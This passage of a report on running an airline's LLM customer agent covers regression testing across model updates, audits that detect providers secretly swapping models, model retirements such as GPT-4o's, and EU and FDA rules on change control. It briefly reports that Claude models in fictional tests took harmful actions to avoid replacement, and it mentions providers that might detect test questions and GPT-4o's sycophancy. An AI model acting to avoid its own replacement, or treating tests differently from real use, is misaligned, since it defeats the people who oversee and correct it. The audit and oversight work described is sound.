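| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP (short programs) | +2.8 points | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |
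| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |

The highest shares come from tests on which the models were often wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the old models got fewer than half of the questions right, and the correct answers lost in the update were mostly ones in which they had little confidence. An agent that already complies with R1 in 99% of cases should lose far fewer. But even on GSM8K, where the old Qwen model was right about 90% of the time, a clearly better successor got 31 questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly. An earlier study, *MUSCLE* (2024), found more such losses in updates with a smaller overall gain.

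The airline also has to allow for chance. Sheng and Lu made the models always choose the most probable next word, so repeating the test would give the same answers, but the airline's agent gives answers that vary between runs. If it has a 97% chance of passing each case, about 3% of the cases it passes in one run will fail in the next, even if nothing changes. The airline should therefore run the old version twice, then check whether the new version fails more of the cases passed in the first run than the repeat did. For R2, where a single failure is serious, staff should read every newly failed case, whatever the average pass rate.

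There is no reliable shortcut for finding the new failures. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would predict which answers an update breaks, but no single signal worked best across all tasks and updates. In three examples, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, and accuracy clearly improved in only one, by 1.8 points.

### How many test cases a comparison needs

A regression test can also miss a decline because it is too small. A standard approximation for the number of cases needed per version is

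n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new compliance rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 99% to 97%:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

In 765 cases, the airline would expect about 8 failures from the old version and 23 from the new one. Smaller declines require many more cases:

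| Fall in compliance | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 99% to 95% | about 280 |
| 99% to 97% | about 765 |
| 99% to 98% | about 2,300 |
| 80% to 77% | about 2,900 |
| 99.9% to 99.7% | about 7,800 |

With only 100 cases per version, the airline would detect a fall from 99% to 97% less than one time in five. A finding of "no significant difference" would then be very weak evidence that the change was safe.

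Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. Roughly 390 are enough if the new version fails on every case the old one failed on, plus some others. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, sharing cases doesn't reduce the number. Near-duplicate cases add little, as in an audit sample.

A release to a few customers can't replace this test. If an airline with 100,000 chats a year gives the new version to 5% of its customers, that version handles about 96 chats a week. Reaching 765 would take eight weeks if every chat tested the rule, and longer in practice because few chats involve a refund above 500 dollars. The small release is more useful for catching problems nobody thought to test for, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

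Rules in code need far fewer test cases. The gate gives identical requests the same result, so a few dozen tests around the edges of the rule may be enough. One should check that amounts still arrive in the expected unit.

### Checking which model answers

The airline can repeat its regression test on the live service to detect changes it didn't make. If it runs the test weekly at the 5% significance level, it should expect two or three false alarms a year. The cost of each check also matters because the checks have to run indefinitely, which is why *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to detect changes with as few queries as possible.

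A dishonest provider makes detection harder. It might serve a cheaper model than the one it bills for, recognise test questions and treat them differently, or mix answers from both models, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains.

Chauvin and colleagues' method is the cheapest of those here with published cost figures. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities on request. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token and stores these values. It repeats this several times and compares the averages with earlier ones. Because the values fluctuate even between identical requests, a statistical test determines whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

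The team tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by only a single training step:

| What the method compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.14 dollars |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 332 dollars |
| The wording of 50-token answers | 0.670 | 146 dollars |

The AUC is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, and guessing would give 0.5. The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices.

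Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. The team flagged only large shifts, so it may have missed smaller ones.

The method can't distinguish a new model from a new prompt or new hardware, so the airline should treat an alarm only as a reason to run its regression test. The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities. A provider could also learn to recognise one-letter requests.

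If a provider returns only text, an auditor can compare the text with the output of her own copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes this approach, which requires a model with downloadable weights. TokenRhythm Technologies uses it in *API-TAIL* (2026) to detect providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The audit has four steps:

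1. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts.
2. Her copy of the model calculates how surprising each answer is.
3. She adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, until the average surprise score is as close to zero as possible. This absorbs honest differences in how providers run a model, which tend to shift all the answers together.
4. She counts the answers that still have a score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest configurations would produce.

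The score of an answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer from another model often contains tokens that the claimed model finds unlikely, which makes z large.

One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The rank-based test and an older method never detected the main substitutes at that rate in the settings where the team compared them.

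The audit was worst at detecting a substitute closely related to the claimed model. With one deployment of Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the claimed Qwen3.8-27B, the audit never detected the substitute when it wrote 10% of the longer answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote 25%.

An airline that uses a closed model such as Claude can't run such an audit, because it has no copy of the model for comparison. It can track the probabilities if the provider returns them. Otherwise it has to rely on its own regression tests, its logs and what the provider tells it.

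## When a model or service is withdrawn

The airline requests its model by snapshot name, so it can choose when to adopt a successor until the developer stops serving the snapshot. After that, it can't keep the behaviour it tested or roll back to it. People who use a consumer app have even less control, because they usually can't request a snapshot and may learn of a withdrawal only days before it happens.

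### What an operator has to redo

The gate, the approval records and the audit log sit outside the model, so they survive its withdrawal. Most of the airline's test results don't, because they describe a model that no longer answers. Before the retirement date, the airline has to:

- adapt the harness to the new model's interface and check that the gate still receives amounts and approvals in the form it expects
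- revise the prompt and test the new wording
- rerun the regression test for all five rules
- retest the guard and the summariser if they used the same model
- run the old model on the test cases one last time and store its answers

The last step is easy to forget, and nobody can do it after the model is withdrawn. An auditor reviewing a disputed refund also can no longer rerun the conversation on the old model to see how often it makes the same mistake.

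Short notice also leaves too little time for a careful release. In two weeks, a release to 5% of customers would yield about 190 chats, fewer than the 765 cases needed to detect a fall in compliance from 99% to 97%. Simulated conversations are faster, but they miss the problems that only real customers cause. The airline should therefore have a second model tested and ready before any notice arrives. It should also compare the notice period for its own snapshot with the time a migration takes, because a developer can set different periods for its app and for operators.

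An airline that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines avoids the deadline, but it has to maintain the serving software itself. The IH-Benchmark results suggest the model may also follow instructions less reliably.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, and most users lost access to the older model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that thousands of people posted petitions and complaints within hours. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the protests, and the company restored GPT-4o as an optional older model.

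OpenAI later conceded that some users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In early 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove the model again. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but kept some customised versions available for longer.

Operators who used the model through the API had a different timetable. Wu reports that the name chatgpt-4o-latest, which gave them the version then running in ChatGPT, stopped working on 17 February. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a fixed, dated snapshot, but when Wu wrote, the newest such snapshot was still from November 2024. Operators who relied on the later behaviour therefore had no fixed version to switch to, even though OpenAI still offered a model called GPT-4o.

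Even between the two removals, users who selected GPT-4o didn't always get it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who valued GPT-4o as a confidant therefore lost it in some of the conversations that mattered most to them.

### What the #Keep4o studies found

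Protesters gathered on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai collected the English posts with this hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came to 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all of them and marked the reasons people gave:

| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the model for work or other tasks | 192 | 13% |
| Attachment to the model as a companion | 402 | 27% |
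| Both | 93 | 6% |

The first two rows include the posts in the third row, so about a third of all posts expressed at least one of these reasons. One person described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice a huge blow. Others had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building routines around them. An airline that has tuned a prompt to one snapshot is in a similar position.

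Lai also concludes that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Lai used word lists to measure two kinds of language and found an association between them in the same posts, but this can't show that one caused the other. Lai acknowledges that people may also exaggerate grief or outrage for a public audience.

Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to sort 61,846 original posts into categories Wu had defined. Besides wanting access to one model, the protesters objected to changes in its behaviour while it was still available, questioned whether the replacement was adequate, and made demands about how OpenAI should manage its models.

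Both studies searched for #Keep4o, a hashtag that calls for keeping the model, so they show why supporters wanted it back but not how many users agreed with them. People who liked GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had little reason to use the hashtag.

### Withdrawals and smaller changes

Users may say that they have "lost" an AI system when the company has closed it, replaced its model or removed a single feature. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, examined 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They sorted the events into six types according to what changed, and recorded the reasons separately. Four cases that the paper discusses show why the distinction matters:

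| Case | What ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Soulmate | The whole service | Whatever users had saved |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Access to one model | The app and other models |
| Character.AI, late 2025 | Open-ended chat for users under 18 | The same chat for adults |
| Replika, 2023 | Erotic role-play | The companion and the user's account |

A company that removes a model or feature can restore it if it still has the old version, as OpenAI did in August 2025. When a company changes who may use a service, users need a way to appeal, for instance if it mistakes an adult for a minor. When a whole service closes, users mostly need notice and their data.

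Do and colleagues rate each event on four risks: how much of the relationship it interrupts, how vulnerable the affected users are, how poorly the company communicates, and how little help it offers with the transition. They compared posts in the platforms' Reddit communities before and after the events, using other communities to account for broader trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a disruption. Reactions were worse on several measures when more of the relationship was lost and when the company gave less help.

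The increases concern what communities wrote, not diagnoses of individual users. Apart from complete losses of access, the team included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction. The results therefore provide little evidence about a typical model update, which may upset hardly anyone.

### China's rules on companion services

Few laws deal directly with how an AI service should end, but China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services do so in a few sentences. Five government agencies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude customer service without such interaction, so the airline's agent would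 not be covered.

City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, sets out the three duties that matter most to users when a service closes:

| Article | What the provider must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Let users copy and delete their conversation data | The file format and how long the data stays available after closure |
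| 20 | Tell users before it ends the service or, if that is impossible, publish a notice promptly | How many days ahead |
| 21 | Offer an easy way to complain, with a set procedure and a deadline for its reply | How long the deadline may be and whether a complaint can delay a closure |

Other articles give providers reasons to close or restrict a service. Article 8 prohibits providers from flattering users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, but not for adults. If a provider discovers a major safety risk, Article 24 requires it to act, for instance by limiting functions or suspending the service.

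The penalties are small for large companies. If no other law sets a penalty, authorities can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 dollars). The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. An order to stop the service does not help users who complain that the provider withdrew it.

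### How Chinese providers closed their agents

Around the date the Measures took effect, three large Chinese apps withdrew the feature that let users create their own characters. One of them, ByteDance's Doubao, has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, though only some of them used the feature. The arrangements below come from Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, and from The Next Web (2026):

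| App | Notice to users | Withdrawal | Access to conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Date unclear | 30 June | None after closure, so users had to copy them beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 July | 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4 July | 10 July for human-like and user-created agents, 15 July for other agent functions | Users had to export them before closure |

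Doubao's users thus had twelve days' notice, and some of Qwen's had six. Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* dates both notices to 3 June, but the other reports place them in early July. Yuanbao's closure and Qwen's first came before the Measures took effect, so the duty to give notice probably didn't apply yet.

Reports also differ on what happens to Doubao's data after 15 October. Global Times' *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* describes permanent deletion. According to Yuan and colleagues, users were notified that they would no longer be able to view or recover the data in the app, and that ByteDance would handle it under its privacy policy. A user who wants her intimate conversations erased can't assume that this second description means permanent deletion.

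The Measures only partly explain the closures. Doubao's notice cited product adjustments, while Yicai Global reports that the companies pointed to uncertainty about the new rules. An industry observer told Global Times that they may also have wanted to spend less on a feature that earned little. Three dedicated companion apps, Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao, stayed open with changes such as stronger protection for minors. ByteDance owns both Doubao and Maoxiang, and some Doubao users suspected that it wanted to move them to a product that earned more. Others replied that Maoxiang's different safeguards and purpose might justify treating it differently.

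### Records without the companion

Yuan and colleagues studied how users reacted on RedNote, a Chinese social network. They randomly sampled 120 relevant posts, with quotas for length, number of comments and date, and analysed the 89 that were still public, along with about 3,400 comments and replies. Posts written after the closures had disappeared most often (14 of 34), so the study may miss some later experiences, including successful migrations.

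Many users saved their chats, character descriptions and images, then loaded them into another app. This didn't always bring back the companion they knew. One user found the new version seemed unaware of their shared past and mentioned events that had never happened. Another recognised the affectionate words but no longer felt any warmth in them. Others had better results. One user's companion talked naturally after the move and could still use details from earlier conversations.

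These differences are unsurprising because a companion, like the airline's agent, consists of a model and the software around it. A chat history records what the old system wrote, but the new app has to find the relevant passage at the right moment, and a different model then interprets it. The new app may also lack functions, such as sending unprompted messages, that some people saw as part of the companion's character. The Measures let users copy their data, but they don't require providers to hand over the model or make the data usable elsewhere.

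People who rebuild a companion on their own computer no longer depend on an app, but they need skill and suitable equipment. One person who was advised to do this replied that they had no computer. Using a model through an API is easier, but the provider can withdraw that model too.

Records are much more useful to the airline's customers. If the airline switches off its agent while a complaint is open, the customer still needs a correct answer, but she doesn't need it from a particular model. A member of staff with the transcript, the booking and the date of the complaint can still meet the two-day limit in R5. The airline therefore has to transfer open cases to staff before it switches the agent off, and give customers a way to get their transcripts afterwards.

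### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights (the numbers set during training) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that see significant internal use. Anthropic could therefore make a retired model available again, but it doesn't promise to do so.

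Anthropic also promises to interview each model when deprecating it, record any preferences it has about future models, and keep the transcript with Anthropic's analysis. It doesn't commit to acting on these preferences. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for users.

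Anthropic gives four reasons for these steps. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse sometimes took harmful actions to avoid it, and the company hopes gentler retirement practices will make this less likely. The most speculative reason is that models might have interests that deserve consideration.

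In practice, an operator gains little from Anthropic's promise to keep the weights. The airline can't request a copy of them, and the document doesn't entitle it to any extra service. The document also names no outside body to check that the weights still exist. If Anthropic closed down, the promise would end at the same time as its customers lost access to all its models.

### Whether developers should keep old models running

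The case for a duty to keep old models available rests on reliance and attachment. Developers encourage people to build work routines and relationships around a model, and only the developer can continue to provide it. A better successor only partly solves this, since it can fail on cases the old model handled correctly. Withdrawal can also distress users who treated the model as a companion.

The most obvious objection to keeping a model running is cost. According to Anthropic, the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Users could pay part of the cost, and some in Yuan and colleagues' study would have accepted reasonable charges to keep their companions. But the price per person rises as others leave. If a model cost a million dollars a month to run, each subscriber's monthly share would rise from 5 dollars to 100 as the number of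 subscribers fell from 200,000 to 10,000.

Keeping an old model available also keeps its faults in use. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model sycophantic, and later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Some users may have been attached to the behaviour that OpenAI considered harmful. A permanent duty to keep models available would make it harder to withdraw such a model, and might lead developers to release fewer models.

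A temporary duty avoids most of these objections. An operator needs both the old and new models to be available for long enough to compare them and move its customers in stages. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, found that warning companion users before an interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those with a strong attachment. Users on RedNote asked for longer notice, complete exports, continued access to read old chats, and help with migration. All of these measures cost far less than running a model forever. The evidence for them is limited, but it is better than the evidence that people need permanent access. The duty would need an exception for urgent safety risks, because even a short overlap may be too long when a model is dangerous.

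### Who can hold the provider to it

The five questions at the beginning of the report have different answers for the three arrangements. They do not cover any further rights that users or operators have under consumer law or a contract's exit clause.

| Question | OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o in ChatGPT | China's Interim Measures | Anthropic's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check compliance? | Yes, users can see the notice and the date | Yes, users can see the notice and try to copy their data | Outsiders can't check that the weights exist |
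| Who may complain? | Any user, to the company or in public | Users and the public, through a channel the provider must offer | Anyone in public, but the document sets out no procedure |
| Who sees the evidence? | OpenAI holds the usage and cost figures | Regulators, through safety reports and inspections | Anthropic |
| What does a breach cost? | Subscriptions and goodwill | Usually a warning first, then a fine of up to 200,000 yuan or an order to stop | Goodwill |
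| Who may change the rule? | OpenAI | The Chinese agencies | Anthropic |

Only the Chinese rules let an outside authority punish a provider, but a company could apparently comply with them by giving only a few days' notice and offering a basic copying function. Complaints also go to the provider first, and one user in Yuan and colleagues' study reported that the contact channel was already gone when they tried to get a refund.

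Anthropic's promise lasts much longer, but users and operators have no evident way to enforce it. In August 2025, GPT-4o's users got the model back within days without a regulator's support, because OpenAI had kept it and was willing to serve it again. Six months later, OpenAI withdrew it on two weeks' notice.

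## Legal duties to keep records, control changes and sustain performance

China's rules on companion services are unusual in covering how an AI service ends. Other laws cover which records a company keeps while a system is running, how it controls changes, and whether the system keeps performing as it should. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its duties in these areas apply only to uses the EU considers high-risk, and the main ones don't take effect until December 2027. They probably don't cover the airline's agent.

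### Who has to comply, and when

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper supported by members such as Apple and Microsoft. The system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

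Answering passengers and paying refunds aren't on the list. Aviation has its own safety legislation, but the agent isn't a safety component either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes from that category systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, service efficiency or convenience.

However, if the airline adapted the agent to rank applicants for cabin crew jobs, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the model's developer had never intended that use. CERRE considers the position less clear when staff rank applicants themselves and use a general assistant only to summarise CVs.

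The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. The articles on reassessment and monitoring after sale are in other parts of the Act, but they cannot apply to any system until the definition of high-risk takes effect.

A system already in service on those dates stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company therefore has a reason to launch early and then leave the system unchanged. But if the developer withdraws the model, the company has to replace it, and the Omnibus doesn't settle whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

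### What the logs must contain

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer need for monitoring.

Article 12 lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a face. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. A log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 but lack the approval field needed to decide whether R1 was met. The article also doesn't require hash chains or outside copies.

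The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. If the airline's refunds were covered and it kept its logs for only six months, an auditor who asked about the 640-dollar payment after seven months could find no record of it.

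Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. If the developer of the underlying model runs the agent and stores its history, the company that built the high-risk system may not control the log. The Act requires that company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs to comply, so it would have to obtain the log through that agreement.

### Human oversight and lasting performance

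Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

None of these duties sets a minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers who had the power to refuse a dangerous command did so only 13.6% of the time. A company could train its staff, give them a stop button and still get similar results, so a regulator would have to ask for tests like that one to find out whether oversight was effective.

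Article 15 comes closest to requiring consistent behaviour over time. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use, so deployers can check the system against it.

The article doesn't require a system to give the same answer to the same question. Sheng and Lu's tests of model updates showed that a new version can match the old one's average accuracy but fail on cases the old one got right. An unchanged accuracy figure does little to protect a job applicant whom the new version wrongly rejects.

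Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use, following a written monitoring plan. The Commission was going to prescribe a binding template for this plan, but the European Union dropped this in the Omnibus. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

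### When an update creates a new system

A provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before releasing it, and must repeat this conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and one of two things is also true:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
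- It alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

CERRE works through the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the system for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis | Probably, if the initial assessment didn't anticipate it |
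| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Unclear, because results may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings | Unclear, because the risks may change although no code has |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version | Depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates |

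CERRE's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, reconfigured filters and new arrangements for human oversight. The Commission is preparing guidelines on which changes matter.

If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original vendor must then give it documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The new assessment can reuse some earlier tests. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, on which the concept of substantial modification draws, a company doesn't have to retest aspects that the change doesn't affect.

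Testing each system separately can miss how an update to one affects the others. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise alarms on the ward, with thresholds that depend on the first system's estimates. The first system's vendor recalibrates it within a plan the vendor declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But it may make the alarms less reliable, even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed.

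The Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, are also excluded if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. As CERRE points out, providers can therefore choose how much to include in the first assessment. Covering more changes takes more work at the start but means fewer reassessments later.

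### The American change control plan

US law has a more formal version of this idea for medical devices. A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without another submission.

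Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe an early form of the plan with two parts, one for the expected changes and one for the methods of making them safely. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three. For software that reads brain scans of stroke patients, they might look like this:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the model on images from newer scanners.
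2. **Modification protocol.** It specifies which images it will collect, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will install the update and inform users.
3. **Impact assessment.** It compares the benefits and risks. For instance, the new version may do worse on images from old scanners, so the protocol includes a separate test on those.

If the retrained model passes every test, the manufacturer can release it. If it fails on old scanners, the manufacturer can't lower the pass mark and still rely on the plan. The device must also keep its intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't use the plan to add tumour diagnosis.

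The plan suits a manufacturer that trains its own model better than one that rents a language model. The FDA expects the plan to cover specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A plan might name a successor snapshot and the tests it has to pass, but permission to adopt "any later model from the same developer" would probably be too vague. If the developer updated the model without changing its name, the new version would reach patients before the manufacturer had run the protocol.

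| | FDA plan | EU exception |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems |
| Who accepts the plan | The FDA, before the manufacturer can rely on it | For most uses in Annex III, the provider itself; for many medical devices, an outside body |
| What the plan contains | The changes, the protocol and the impact assessment | The planned changes, their effect on performance and the means of keeping the system compliant |
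| A significant change outside the plan | New submission | New conformity assessment |

The main difference is that an FDA reviewer reads the plan before the changes begin and can reject a vague one, while an EU company that ranks job applicants writes and assesses its own. An authority may not see the EU company's plan until something has gone wrong. This makes the EU exception easier to use, but also easier to apply too broadly.

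### What developers tell the Commission

Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude have separate duties under the AI Act. They can meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", a category that generally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

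Companies that sign this chapter commit to sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. As Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, explains, the report has to describe how the company intends the model to behave:

- the principles the model should follow
- how it should rank different principles and instructions, such as a user's request and the system prompt
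- the topics on which it should refuse
- the system prompt

The Code doesn't specify which prompt to provide, although a developer may use several with one model. Chan argues that the AI Office needs the prompts for all of the developer's own products. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction to take a non-partisan viewpoint on some political questions, but its prompt for operators did not. A regulator who saw only one prompt would misjudge the risk of political manipulation.

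Chan also suggests checking the submitted prompts against those that outsiders have extracted from the products. This would have been useful when xAI's published prompt for Grok differed from the one in use. However, a report records the prompt at only one moment, so it could miss a change like the unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025, which lasted only hours.

Probably none of this covers the airline's own prompt. Chan notes that a developer can't foresee what its customers will write, and most of those customers have no duties as providers of such a model. The reports go to the AI Office, so signing doesn't oblige a developer to show the airline anything.

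Signing the Code has a limited legal effect. Developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission considers it adequate, but the Omnibus states that the Code creates no presumption that they comply. The Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. Chan therefore expects the Code to serve as a benchmark for these companies too.

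The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so a signatory that omits a prompt from its report risks a fine only if the omission also breaches a legal duty.

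The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own model. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to retain data. If a company under investigation promises to change its conduct, the Office can make the promise binding and enforce it with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities still supervise an airline that builds its agent on another company's model.

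### A consumer's right to leave

The AI Act gives a ChatGPT subscriber no say when the product changes. EU consumer law gives her a little. Directive 2019/770 covers digital services that consumers pay for with money, and many that they pay for with personal data. Under Article 19, a company that supplies such a service over time may change it beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract, but only on these conditions:

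1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, such as a new technical environment or a growing number of users.
2. The consumer pays nothing extra.
3. The company informs her clearly.
4. If the change harms her access or use in more than a minor way, the company also tells her reasonably far in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. The notice has to explain her right to end the contract or, if the company offers it, her option to keep the unchanged version.

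In the last case, she can cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so an affected subscriber in the EU would have had until about 15 March to cancel, provided she could show that losing one model among several was more than a minor harm. The test is objective, so her attachment to GPT-4o might carry little weight unless the replacement was also worse at something the service was supposed to do.

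If she leaves, she can get back the share of her subscription that she paid in advance and request the content she created, but she can't demand the old model. She has no right to leave under Article 19 if the company lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still conforms to the contract, although the four conditions still apply. This exception gives companies a reason to run both versions side by side. Article 19 covers changes to a service, so the contract and national law mostly govern a decision to close the whole service.

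The directive helps neither the airline nor its passengers here. The airline isn't a consumer, so it can't use Article 19 against the developer of its model. Its passengers have bought a flight, and the directive doesn't cover a service just because a company delivers part of it digitally.

### Which duties bind the airline

If the airline serves customers in the EU, these rules apply to its agent as follows:

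| Duty | Does it bind the airline? |
|---|---|
| Logging, oversight, consistent performance, monitoring and reassessment under the AI Act | No, because the agent isn't high-risk |
| Telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50 of the AI Act) | Yes, since 2 August 2026, unless it is obvious |
| Supporting staff in learning about AI (Article 4 of the AI Act) | Yes, but without a required level of knowledge |
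| Describing intended behaviour and system prompts under the Code of Practice | No, only developers that have signed |
| FDA change control plan | No, the agent isn't a medical device |
| Conditions for changing a digital service (Directive 2019/770) | Probably not |

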